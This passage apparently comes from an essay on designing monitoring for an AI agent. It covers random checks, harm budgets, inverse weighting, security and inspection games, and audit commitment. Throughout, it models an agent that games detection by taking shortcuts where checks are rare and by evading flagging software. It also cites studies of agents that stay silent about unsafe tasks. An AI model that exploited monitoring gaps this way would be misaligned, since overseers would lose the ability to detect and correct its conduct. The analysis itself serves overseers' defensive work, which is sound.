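The guarantee is also weaker in a working system than in theory. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, track the remaining budget while a language model writes its reply, and prove that the solution to their idealized problem is safe with probability one. Their practical version, which uses a learned estimate and a limited search, produced safe replies 91% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through safety training.

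### Dividing a budget that counts only detections

All of these methods start from a harm score for every act. If unchecked acts are scored as zero, a stricter way of adding up the scores may change very little.

If a daily budget must hold every day, but the remaining budget shrinks only when a check finds a shortcut, the agent can still take about 125 shortcuts, as it did under the average limit.

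Separate limits for each kind of job seem more promising, because they stop the agent from using its whole budget in one place. Suppose the overseer gives each kind a third of the budget, or 3.33 detected shortcuts a day. The agent can then take

- 3.33 / 0.5 = 6.7 shortcuts in A
- 3.33 / 0.2 = 16.7 shortcuts in B
- 3.33 / 0.05 = 66.7 shortcuts in C

That makes 90 in all, nine times the intended limit, and about three-quarters of them are in C.

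Separate limits do work if the overseer sets each one to the monitoring rate times the true harm it will accept from that kind of job. To allow 3.33 true shortcuts of each kind, the limits on detections would have to be about 1.67 in A, 0.67 in B and 0.17 in C. Total true harm is then 10, and the agent gains 40 a day. It would gain 50 if it could use the whole allowance in A, so separate limits lower its gain by 10 without reducing total harm. That loss may be acceptable when each kind of job affects different people and no one group should bear all the harm.

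### Counting each detection for what it represents

Inverse weighting makes the same correction with one budget. It divides each detection by the monitoring rate, so a detection counts as 2 in A, 5 in B and 20 in C. Survey statisticians use the same idea, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

If the agent commits x_i violations in situation i, each doing h_i units of harm, checks find m_i x_i of them on average. The expected weighted total is

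Σ (1 / m_i) × m_i x_i h_i = Σ x_i h_i

The monitoring rates cancel, leaving the true harm. The agent therefore takes 10 shortcuts, all in A, as it would under a true-harm budget. The overseer detects about 5 of them and counts each as 2. Expected true harm returns to 10.

The same change works in training. If the penalty for a detected shortcut is λ / m_i, the average penalty per shortcut is λ everywhere. As λ rises, the agent stops taking shortcuts in C when λ reaches 3 and in B when it reaches 4. When λ reaches 5, the agent is indifferent about taking shortcuts in A, and the algorithm can settle on 10 of them.

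The overseer has to know the monitoring rates. Suppose it believes it checks 5% of C but actually checks 2%. Each shortcut in C then adds an average of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to the total instead of 1. The agent gets 7.5 per unit of budget in C and only 5 in A, so it takes 25 shortcuts in C. Checks that miss violations have the same effect. An inspector who checks 5% of jobs and recognizes two in five of the violations in them finds only 2% of all violations.

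### The price is noise

A weighted total is right on average but can be far off on any one day. If each of x shortcuts is checked independently with probability m, the estimate has a variance of x(1 − m) / m. The table shows the result for an agent that takes 10 shortcuts a day, all in one kind of job.

| Job | What one detection counts | Standard deviation of the daily estimate | Days with nothing detected |
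|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| B | 5 | 6.3 | 11% |
| C | 20 | 13.8 | 60% |

(With exactly 5 checks in every 100 jobs, the figures for C are slightly lower, at 13 and 58%.)

In C, the daily estimate can be 0, 20 or 40, but never 10. An overseer who compared each day's estimate with the limit would see no harm on 60% of days and a serious breach on the others, although the agent did the same thing every day. Averaging over a longer period fixes this, but C needs 19 days of checks to produce an estimate as steady as one day's estimate in A.

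Capping the weights would reduce the noise but reopen the gap. If no detection can count for more than 10, each shortcut in C adds only 0.5 to the total on average, so the agent gains 6 per unit of budget there. It would take 20 shortcuts in C and do twice the intended harm. Any cap above 12 is safe in this example, but the overseer would need to know the agent's gains to work that out.

The pessimistic limit that Chittepu and colleagues used in 2025 suits this problem better. Suppose the overseer averages the weighted total over 30 days and requires 95% confidence that true harm is no more than 10 a day. An agent that takes its shortcuts in A can average about 9 a day, while one that takes them in C can average only about 6.6, because the estimate there is less certain. This gives the agent a reason to prefer places where checks are frequent.

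### Every place needs some random checks

Inverse weighting cannot estimate harm in situations that are never checked, because there are no detections to weight. A limit on true harm therefore needs a minimum rate of random checks in every situation the agent can reach. The overseer should also sample from a catch-all category for situations nobody thought to list.

The checks have to be random because the weights depend on a known probability. An overseer who inspects only jobs that look suspicious learns little about the others. Extra inspections on suspicion are still useful, as long as the overseer leaves their results out of the estimate or can calculate each job's total chance of a check.

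The minimum rate also determines how quickly a clean record becomes informative. Suppose a fraction p of jobs contain a violation and n random checks find none. The probability of that is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no violations, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation is good for n above about 30. A hundred clean checks are therefore consistent with violations in 3% of jobs. In the 2025 study of high-confidence limits, 30 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 10%, just enough to support the failure rate the researchers had promised.

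The overseer needs about 300 clean checks of each kind of job to support a bound of 1%, or one shortcut a day in that kind. That takes 6 days in A, 15 in B and 60 in C. The bound applies only to the kind of job the checks came from, so two clean months in A are no evidence about C. It also assumes that checks catch every violation. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A clean record is also evidence about the particular agent that produced it, so if the developer retrains that agent on day 40, the overseer may have to start counting again.

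### Fines that follow the same formula

Economists reached a similar rule for fines. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment, which is the chance of detection times the fine. In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the rule that follows for offenders who care only about averages:

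fine = harm / probability of detection

An offender who faces this fine pays, on average, exactly for the harm done. If each unit of harm is priced at 5, multiplying by the weights of 2, 5 and 20 gives a fine per shortcut of 10 in A, 25 in B and 100 in C.

A fine sets a price on harm, though, and lets the agent choose how much to cause. If a unit of harm were worth 4.5 instead of 5, the agent would take all 100 shortcuts in A and pay the fines, because it gains 5 from each one. Economists may regard that as efficient, since the gain is larger than the harm. An overseer who wants no more than 10 units of harm also needs a limit, or a price that adjusts until the agent stays within 10 units.

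Becker pointed out that a high fine with few checks can deter as well as a low fine with many, and costs less to enforce. In the extreme case, the overseer would check almost nothing and impose enormous fines. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons against this. One is that a very large fine may also deter risk-averse people from useful work that comes close to breaking the rules. Becker's argument also depends on the overseer continuing to check at the same rate after the fine goes up.

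False accusations are another reason. Suppose checks wrongly flag 1% of honest jobs. Even if the agent takes no shortcuts, 75 checks a day produce an average of 0.75 false detections, which the weights turn into 3 units of apparent harm, nearly a third of the budget. The penalty for an agent falsely accused in C would be 100, ten times as much as in A.

Automated checks can do much worse than 1%. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 replies. It classified only 94 as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 safe. One reply it flagged as unsafe told a novelist to call a locksmith.

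The simplest obstacle is that fines have a ceiling. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and an overseer of an AI system may have nothing more severe than shutting it down. Training algorithms often have a ceiling as well, such as the maximum that Peng and colleagues placed on λ. If the largest possible penalty is F, a violation that gains the agent g remains worthwhile unless

m > g / F

With a ceiling of 50, a shortcut in C carries an average penalty of 2.5 and gains the agent 3, so the agent takes all 100 shortcuts. To deter it, the overseer must check more than 6% of the jobs in C, which means at least 7 checks a day instead of 5. If the total stays at 75, the two extra checks must come from A or B.

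## Dividing a fixed number of checks between places

An overseer with 75 checks a day can check C more often only by checking A or B less, and the agent may respond by moving elsewhere, so the overseer has to choose all three rates together. The best-developed method for doing so comes from research on guarding airports, flights and wildlife parks, where defenders have far fewer patrols than places to protect. It gives a definite answer for the three kinds of job, but a poor one if the agent is spending a detected-harm budget.

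### One attack on one target

A Stackelberg security game, or security game for short, has a defender, an attacker and a list of targets. The defender commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the patrols will be on a particular day, and then attacks one target. The game is named after the economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond.

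Each target has four payoffs, one for each side when the target is covered and one for each side when it is not. Suppose the attacker gets u_i from target i if it is uncovered and v_i if it is covered, and the defender covers it with probability m_i. The attacker expects

(1 − m_i) u_i + m_i v_i

and picks the target where this is highest. Coverage of the other targets makes no difference to the outcome of the attack. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, used this fact to make large games solvable. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 patrols to 100 targets, but the defender only has to choose 100 probabilities.

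Committing first can help the defender even though the attacker gets to see the plan. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, give a small example, with the leader's payoff listed first in each cell:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to b gets 3, because the follower switches to d. A leader who commits to a coin toss between a and b averages 3.5, because the follower still prefers d.

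### Levelling the targets

To solve a security game, start with no coverage and add it where the attacker would strike. Once the best target is only as attractive as the second best, cover both, keeping them equally attractive. Then bring in the third, and continue until the coverage runs out or some target is fully covered. Kiekintveld and colleagues call this algorithm ORIGAMI. If x is the attacker's expected payoff at the end, every target worth more than x when uncovered gets

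m_i = (u_i − x) / (u_i − v_i)

and the others get nothing.

In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) compare the method to pouring water into connected tanks with floors at different depths. The water fills the deepest tank first and always settles at one level.

Dividing checks among the three kinds of job becomes a security game if a check stops any shortcut it finds, so that a caught agent gains nothing, and if the overseer loses whatever the agent gains. The overseer has 75 checks to divide among 100 jobs of each kind, so the three checking rates must add up to 75%.

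1. With no checks, the agent would take a shortcut in A for a gain of 5. Checking 20% of A lowers the expected gain there to 4, level with B.
2. Checking 40% of A and 25% of B lowers both to 3, level with C. That uses 65 checks.
3. The last 10 checks lower all three together, to about 2.87.

The final rates are about 43% in A, 28% in B and 4% in C. The agent's expected gain is then the same in all three places, and no other split of the 75 checks would make its highest expected gain lower. Under the overseer's original rates of 50%, 20% and 5%, the agent could have expected a gain of 3.2 by choosing B.

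### The same checks against a budget

An agent with a detected-harm budget of 10 takes many shortcuts, and the checks only record them. At the rates that solve the security game, a shortcut in C still gains 3 and uses only about 0.04 of the budget. The agent takes all 100 shortcuts in C and uses the rest of its budget on about 20 in B. That makes about 120 shortcuts a day, only slightly fewer than the 125 under the original rates.

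Equal rates of 25% do much better, limiting the agent to 40 shortcuts wherever it takes them.

The overseer can improve on this by using what it knows about the agent's gains. The agent goes where gain divided by monitoring rate is highest. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to choose A and wants to check A as often as possible. To keep B and C from becoming more attractive than A, it must check B at least four-fifths as often as A, and C at least three-fifths as often. The three rates then add up to at least 2.4 times A's rate, so A's rate can be at most 75 / 2.4 = 31.25%. B gets 25% and C gets 18.75%, which makes the rates proportional to the gains.

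At exactly these rates, the agent is indifferent between the three places. Rounding to 31, 25 and 19 checks makes it slightly prefer A, where it takes 10 / 0.31, or about 32, shortcuts.

| Rates in A, B and C | Best expected gain from one shortcut, if checks block | Shortcuts a day under a detected-harm budget, if checks only record |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 5% | 3.20 | 125 |
| 43%, 28%, 4% | 2.87 | 120 |
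| 25%, 25%, 25% | 3.75 | 40 |
| 31%, 25%, 19% | 3.45 | 32 |

Equal checking rates do well against an agent with a detected-harm budget, but they are the worst split against a single attack. The best split against a single attack, as in the security game, is one of the worst against a budget. It leaves C almost unchecked because a single shortcut there can never gain more than 3, however rarely the overseer checks. An agent with a detected-harm budget can then take all 100 shortcuts in C.

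An overseer therefore needs to know what limits the agent before using a formula to divide checks. With a true-harm budget or inverse weighting, the split does not affect expected harm. If the agent instead incurs a fixed penalty for each detected shortcut, checking rates proportional to the gains are again best. They deter every shortcut with a penalty just over 16, while the security-game rates would need a penalty of about 70.

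### Thirty-two or fifty-three

The figure of 32 shortcuts depends on the agent's very slight preference for A. With 31 checks in A, 25 in B and 19 in C, the agent can gain about 161 a day in A, 160 in B or 158 in C. If it chose C, it would gain only 2% less but take 53 shortcuts instead of 32. It could also choose C at the exact rates, where it has no reason to prefer A.

Researchers usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one that is best for the defender. They usually justify this seemingly generous assumption on the grounds that the defender can shift a little coverage to make that target strictly better for the attacker, as the rounding did here.

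Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that the result can be fragile. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the best commitment either involves no randomizing or leaves the follower with an equally good reply that is worse for the leader. The example from Paruchuri and colleagues is the second case. When the leader plays *a* two-thirds of the time, the follower is indifferent between *c* and *d*, but the leader gets 3.67 if the follower plays *d* and 1.67 if it plays *c*.

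When one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, as in the security game, replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The 2.87 in that game therefore doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties. Under the detected-harm budget, the agent maximizes its own gain while the overseer tries to limit harm, so options that are equally good for the agent can differ greatly in harm.

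Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study applicants who may exaggerate a claim to get a larger payment, and an overseer who sets an audit rate for each size of claim. They assume that applicants who are indifferent between honesty and lying will do whichever is worse for the overseer. In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2, the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and each audit costs the overseer 1. If the overseer audits exactly 25% of claims for 2, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent. If they lie, the overseer's average payoff per applicant is 0.25. At a rate just above 25%, they are honest, and the payoff is almost 1.875.

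No audit rate achieves exactly 1.875, so the example has no best policy, but some policies come as close to that value as the overseer likes. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding such a policy and adapt it to an overseer with a fixed number of audits. The algorithm makes the tempting false claims almost equally attractive, leaving a small gap so that applicants are never exactly indifferent.

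In practice the gap should probably not be tiny, because the overseer's estimates won't be that precise. With 28, 25 and 22 checks, the agent takes 36 shortcuts in A, and it would lose about 10% of its gain by switching to B and 24% by switching to C. That margin seems worth four more shortcuts a day.

*Pure or Unstable* recommends solutions that allow for any reply within some distance of the attacker's best one. However, Bulinski and colleagues say these methods do not scale to large games.

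### An attacker who knows less, or learns slowly

Security games assume that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. This is plausible for someone who has watched a building for months, or for an AI system that has learned the probabilities over thousands of training episodes. A system in its first week of use may know little about them.

One remedy is to model an imperfect attacker, who picks better targets more often but not always, so that the overseer can exploit the mistakes. In the extreme case, a single attacker chooses between A, B and C at random. The overseer should then put all 75 checks in A, which reduces its average loss from 2.87 to 2.75. But if the attacker knows the rates, it will attack B and gain 4. In this example, wrongly assuming a fully informed attacker adds only 0.12 to the average loss, much less than the overseer could lose by wrongly assuming a careless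 one. Models of imperfect attackers also need data on how attackers choose, and they are harder to solve.

An agent may also fail to reach its best reply because it learns in small steps. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) study teams of AI agents that share a reward for every completed task, including unsafe ones. Any agent that sees an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and penalizes those that failed to report.

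Suppose four agents share one policy and witness a task worth 1, and their expected penalties for silence total 1.5. The team's payoff is −0.5 if all four stay silent and 0 if all report, so reporting is better. But if each agent starts to report 1% of the time, the chance that the task is completed falls to 0.99⁴, or about 96%, while the expected penalties fall by only 1%. The payoff drops to about −0.52, so training pushes the agents back towards silence.

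Casheekar and Tangirala focus enough audits on one group that it learns to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop some of the tasks, which removes part of the other groups' reason to stay silent, so the next group needs fewer audits. They compared this with an allocation designed only to make silence unprofitable for every possible coalition of agents, using the same audit budget and total expected penalty. Across 24 simulated networks, their allocation reduced the share of unsafe tasks completed by 42 percentage points.

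Moving audits around had a large effect, but most teams still fell short. Under the two allocations that met the researchers' condition, at most 26 of 192 runs stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of the legitimate ones.

### Gains the overseer has to guess

The solutions above also require knowing the agent's gains. If the overseer doesn't know them, equal rates are the safest choice against a detected-harm budget, because the lowest rate sets the ceiling on harm and no other split has a higher lowest rate. Equal rates do worse than the split chosen with known gains by the difference between 40 and 32.

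An overseer with a rough idea of the agent's gains can do a little better. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have the familiar gains of 5, 4 and 3 or the same gains reversed. The split of 31, 25 and 19 checks would hold the first type of agent to 32 shortcuts but allow the second 53, all in C. With 26, 23 and 26 checks, the first type would take about 38 shortcuts in A, and the second would take about 38 in C.

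Paruchuri and colleagues solve games of this kind, in which the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The overseer also has to estimate the probabilities, and one who has never caught the second type may be tempted to give it a probability of zero.

Other researchers give each payoff a range instead of a single value and look for a plan that does tolerably well anywhere in the range. Such a plan does somewhat worse at the most likely values but guards against poor results at the others.

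*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models targets whose value changes from day to day, and allows the attacker and defender to differ in how much they dislike that uncertainty. The test case groups 1,592 GPS readings from collared elephants in Lobéké National Park into ten places that poachers might target, with two patrols to protect them. A more risk-averse poacher spreads attacks over more places, and the best response is to concentrate patrols where elephants appear most often.

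Allowing for risk aversion improved results on later data mainly when each patrol could protect only one place. When patrols could visit several, the gain was close to zero. Sinha also proves that even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard, and both methods tested reached the one-hour time limit on the largest simulated games. An overseer with a few dozen categories of work could probably run the computation, but the benefit may be too small to justify it.

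### Checks that miss things

If every check has the same chance of missing a violation, the best split stays the same, but the agent gets away with more. The best split changes when checks are more reliable in some places than in others. For example, if the overseer checks 25% of every kind of job but recognizes only half of the shortcuts in C, the agent moves to C and takes 80 shortcuts.

A quick first look can make thorough checks more effective. In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, Liu and Shen let the overseer investigate some targets for clues before deciding which to audit. The clues are unreliable because a violation may leave none and an innocent target may produce one. To keep the problem manageable, Liu and Shen look mainly at plans that decide whether to audit a target using only the clues found there. The best such plan can always audit a target that shows a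 clue, and it audits the rest at random. In their experiments, even a small budget for the first look helped the overseer significantly.

The benefit can also be large in the three-job example. Suppose software screens all 300 jobs without using any of the checks, and flags 60% of shortcuts and 5% of honest work. The overseer checks every flagged job and spreads the remaining checks evenly over the others. The chance of detecting a shortcut rises from 25% to about 68%, and the agent can take only about 15 shortcuts.

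This assumes that the agent cannot influence the flags. If it learns to take shortcuts that the software never flags, the overseer wastes about 13 checks a day on false alarms. The agent can then take about 46 shortcuts, more than the 40 it could take with no screening. The random checks of unflagged jobs would reveal the problem, because they would find more shortcuts than the software's supposed accuracy implies.

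### More than one overseer

Sometimes several organizations watch the same agent. Gan and colleagues mention the US Coast Guard and local police, who patrol some of the same ports independently. An AI system might similarly have a developer, a customer and a regulator checking its work.

The mildest problem is duplication. If two overseers each check a random 12.5% of jobs without comparing lists, they sometimes pick the same job, so the combined rate is 23.4% instead of 25%. The agent gets about 43 shortcuts instead of 40.

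Conflicting priorities can do far more damage. Suppose one overseer cares only about A and the other only about C, and each puts its half of the 75 checks there, leaving B unchecked. The agent takes all 100 shortcuts in B without using any of its budget, then uses the budget to take 27 more in A. Each overseer's choice is sensible given what it cares about, but the agent takes 127 shortcuts in total.

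Gan and colleagues study a model in which each defender may protect any target, but the defenders value the targets differently. A defender may reduce coverage of a target it cares less about to draw the attacker there. An exact equilibrium may not exist, and determining whether one does is NP-hard. However, the defenders always have a set of plans from which none of them can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own, and the researchers show how to compute it efficiently.

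Such an arrangement is stable, but it may be much worse than a joint plan. If the overseers agreed on a minimum checking rate for every kind of job, they would prevent the worst outcome in the example, though each would have to use some checks on harm it cares little about.

### A simple rule and one more inspector

*When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies an administrator who sends inspectors to several locations and fines anyone caught cheating. Users at each location differ in how much they gain from cheating. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so it helps to know how much worse a simple rule does.

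The greedy rules build an allocation by repeatedly sending resources where they add the most, and they always achieve at least half of the best possible result. With one additional inspector, they do at least as well as the best allocation without that inspector, so hiring another inspector may be easier than finding the best allocation.

In a case study of parking at Stanford University, Jalota and colleagues estimate that their method would raise permit income by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2%, compared with existing enforcement. Users in the model decide only whether to cheat where they already are, so the guarantee does not cover displacement to other locations.

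### Assigning reviewers to AI systems

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI at three stages. Co-author Milind Tambe worked on many of the security games in use at airports and ports.

The first use is checking training data. Developers pay many people to compare AI replies, and some of them might corrupt their answers on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5% of such data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The developer would commit to rechecking answers at random, with more attention to those that most influence training.

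The second use is testing a model before release. An organization with too few reviewers must divide them between areas such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be common but minor, while medical errors are rarer and more harmful. Solving the game would determine how many reviewers each area gets, and they would then look for failures with their usual methods. The third use is deciding which of several models to trust with which tasks, on the assumption that failures are most likely where protection is weakest.

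The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and it describes several difficulties. To fill in the payoffs, a developer would have to estimate the harm each corrupted answer causes, using noisy data and dealing with people who may be working together. Reviewers and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no existing model combines them well. Many tasks are chains of steps instead of separate targets. Once a system is in use, the range of possible tasks is open-ended, and the risks have to be learned as it runs. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that security games assume a very strong attacker, but defend this as a cautious starting point.

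Their attacker may be a malicious person or a stand-in for uncertainty about where a model will fail. They say they focus on people and institutions instead of treating the model as the opponent. The standard game may fit a dishonest data worker who has one chance to do damage. An AI system that takes thousands of actions under a limit on detected harm faces a different problem, and the standard solution could let it take 120 shortcuts, where equal checking rates would allow 40. The proposal could cover this case, but only if it modeled the limit as well as the targets.

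### Checking where things went wrong before

Many overseers use a simpler rule and send checks where they have found problems in the past. This works well when the failure rate does not depend on how often the overseer checks. Suppose the agent makes honest mistakes in 12% of jobs in A, 4% in B and 1% in C, and a check corrects any mistake it finds. Putting all 75 checks in A corrects 9 mistakes a day, while checking all three places at the same rate corrects about 4. If mistakes in some places do more harm, as in the medical example, the overseer should multiply each failure rate by the harm per failure.

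Dividing checks in proportion to the estimated number of shortcuts can fail badly against an agent that adapts. At the original inspection rates of 50% in A, 20% in B and 5% in C, the overseer would estimate no shortcuts in A, 25 in B and 100 in C, even after inverse weighting. Dividing the 75 checks in those proportions puts none in A, 15 in B and 60 in C. The agent then takes 100 shortcuts in A and about 67 in B.

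The next reports show shortcuts only in B, so the overseer moves all 75 checks there. The agent then takes every shortcut in A and C and about 13 in B, for a total of 213. From then on, the overseer detects 10 shortcuts a day, all in B, which seems to confirm that B is the right place to check.

A minimum of 10 checks in each kind of job prevents this trap. But if the other 45 checks follow the latest estimates, the agent still moves back and forth between A and B and takes 100 shortcuts a day, because the overseer is always responding to where the agent was before the checks moved.

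An overseer who does not know which kind of failure to expect can split the difference, at some cost in both cases:

| Checks in A, B and C | Honest mistakes corrected, out of 17 a day | Shortcuts by an agent with a detected-harm budget |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 0, 0 | 9.0 | 213 |
| 45, 15, 15 | 6.2 | 67 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 4.3 | 40 |

Temporarily moving some checks can help the overseer tell which kind of failure it has. If failures continue at the same rate in each place, past failure rates are a good guide to where to check. If failures move away from the extra checks, the overseer should go back to check rates that still work when the agent responds to them.

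## Deciding when to check, what to announce and how much to penalize

An overseer who has decided where to check must still decide how often to check, what to tell the agent and how heavily to penalize a violation. These decisions affect each other. A larger penalty makes violations less attractive, but the overseer may respond by checking less, and the agent could then violate as often as before.

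### A larger penalty with no effect

In an inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to check and an inspected party chooses whether to break the rules. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied early versions for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reviews later work, including models for verifying data that the inspected party could falsify.

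Suppose the agent gains 4 from a violation if nobody checks and loses 16 if the overseer catches it. The overseer loses 1 with each check, but the check prevents 10 units of harm if there is a violation. The table lists the overseer's payoff first in each cell.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −1, −16 |
| Overseer does not check | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In it, the agent chooses at random whether to violate, and the overseer chooses at random whether to check. If the agent always complied, the overseer would stop checking, and the agent would then do better by violating. If the agent always violated, the overseer would check everything, and the agent would stop violating.

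At a checking rate of m, a violation gives the agent an average of

4(1 − m) − 16m = 4 − 20m

which is zero at m = 20%. The overseer is indifferent when the harm a check prevents, on average, equals its cost, which happens when the agent violates 10% of the time. In equilibrium, then, the overseer checks 20% of jobs and the agent violates in 10%.

If the agent's loss doubles to 32, the agent becomes indifferent at a checking rate of 4/36, or about 11%, so the overseer checks a little over half as often. The violation rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on what a check costs the overseer and how much harm it prevents. A lower cost per check would help more than a larger penalty. If each check cost 0.5, the violation rate would fall to 5%.

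This prediction assumes that both sides reach the equilibrium and stay there. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy peers who did better. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until chance eliminates one of the strategies. High penalties do suppress crime in these simulations, and so do penalties barely larger than the gain from crime. Penalties in between work worst.

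When inspectors are very scarce, the penalty stops mattering, and a population in which crime starts out rare ends up entirely criminal. Because crime is rare at first, the few inspectors find little and copy colleagues who do better by not checking, until none of them checks. Inspectors in the model change only by copying one another, so when crime rises, nobody resumes checking. Real inspectors can resume without copying anyone, but the result is still a warning to overseers who want to cut checks because they find nothing.

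### Committing to a checking rate

The outcome changes if the overseer can set a checking policy in advance and commit to it. At a checking rate just above 20%, the agent loses a little on average by violating, so it complies. The overseer spends about 0.2 per job on checks and suffers no harm.

| | Agent's loss when caught | Checking rate | Violation rate | Overseer's average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
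| No commitment | 16 | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| No commitment | 32 | 11% | 10% | 1 |
| Commitment | 16 | just above 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Commitment | 32 | just above 11% | 0 | 0.11 |

The larger penalty benefits the overseer only if it commits to an audit policy in advance. Das and colleagues prove a general version of this for applicants who may exaggerate a claim. With commitment, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts the overseer. If the penalty doubles, the overseer can halve the audit rate and spend less on audits without changing any applicant's incentives. When each audit has a fixed cost, setting audit rates after seeing the claims has no advantage over fixing them in advance, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. However, their model leaves out false accusations.

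In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) consider inspections that can raise false alarms. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will comply if the inspector announces the procedure beforehand.

An overseer's commitment to an announced checking rate is hardest to keep once every agent complies. Each check then costs 1 and finds nothing, so cutting checks is an obvious way to save money. It helps if outsiders can verify that the overseer is keeping to the announced rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect, with a probability that can be verified. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a random draw that the overseer logs and a third party can audit.

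### Checks the agent can count

In Dresher's original game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the inspected party can see each inspection. Von Stengel's version lets the inspector commit to a strategy in advance and allows several violations, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material.

Suppose the overseer can make only one check in two days. If the agent cannot tell whether the check has happened, the overseer can toss a coin to choose the day. The agent then faces a 50% chance of a check on the first day, well above 20%, and has no reason to violate on either day.

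If the agent can see the check, using it on the first day leaves the agent free to violate on the second. By von Stengel's formula, the overseer should check on the first day with probability one in six, and otherwise on the second. The agent complies on the first day and violates on the second only if the check has been used, so the expected number of violations is one-sixth. A one-in-six chance of a check is below the usual 20% threshold, but it is enough to deter a first-day violation because complying preserves the agent's chance to violate unchecked on the second day.

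Hiding the check removes that one-sixth of a violation. If the overseer cannot hide it, deciding independently at random each day whether to check also works, because the agent then learns nothing about tomorrow from seeing a check today. The overseer must have the capacity to run more checks in some weeks than in others.

The inspector's best probability of checking on a given day depends only on how many days and checks remain, so an inspector who doesn't know how many violations went unnoticed can still use it.

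### An AI solver and an AI auditor

When one AI system checks another, training can change how often the checker looks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to examine the answers. The equilibrium rates are

audit rate = (solver's gain from a bad answer) / (difference in its reward between passing and failing an audit)

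bad-answer rate = (cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

A larger penalty for the solver therefore lowers the audit rate but does not change the rate of bad answers. To reduce bad answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. If the auditor loses 1 for each audit and gains 10 for each catch, 10% of answers are bad, as in the first example. If the auditor also loses another 1 for each false alarm, the rate rises to about 18%.

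As in the gridworld experiments, training can produce this behaviour without either system reasoning about incentives. But training may not settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues use a controller to change the rewards as the two systems learn.

In the experiment, one language model, the solver, learned to write code, and another, the auditor, learned to find bugs in it. Each had 7 billion parameters. The solver could decline a problem, and the auditor could respond with a test that it expected the code to fail. The controller tried eight reward schemes and gradually favoured those that led to the best results. Wrong solutions fell from 62% of all responses to 29%. Under either of two fixed schemes, the figure was about 60%.

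On 400 problems from another benchmark, the model submitted wrong solutions to 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained on fixed right-or-wrong rewards. It also declined far more problems and solved fewer overall. Each method had only one training run. The experiment also compared whole reward schemes, so it doesn't show whether a larger penalty alone would have weakened auditing.

### Too few checks to deter everyone

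Commitment does not help if the overseer cannot check at the threshold rate. Suppose deterrence needs a rate of 20% at each of two sites, and the overseer can average only 10% across them. Checking both sites at 10% deters nobody, while checking only one site at 20% deters everyone there.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this reasoning to explain why police might concentrate on an arbitrary group. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes commit a crime.

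The crackdown has to be public, since nobody changes their behaviour because of a check they don't expect. It can also target an arbitrary group, such as the brown-eyed people in the example, who are no more likely than others to commit a crime.

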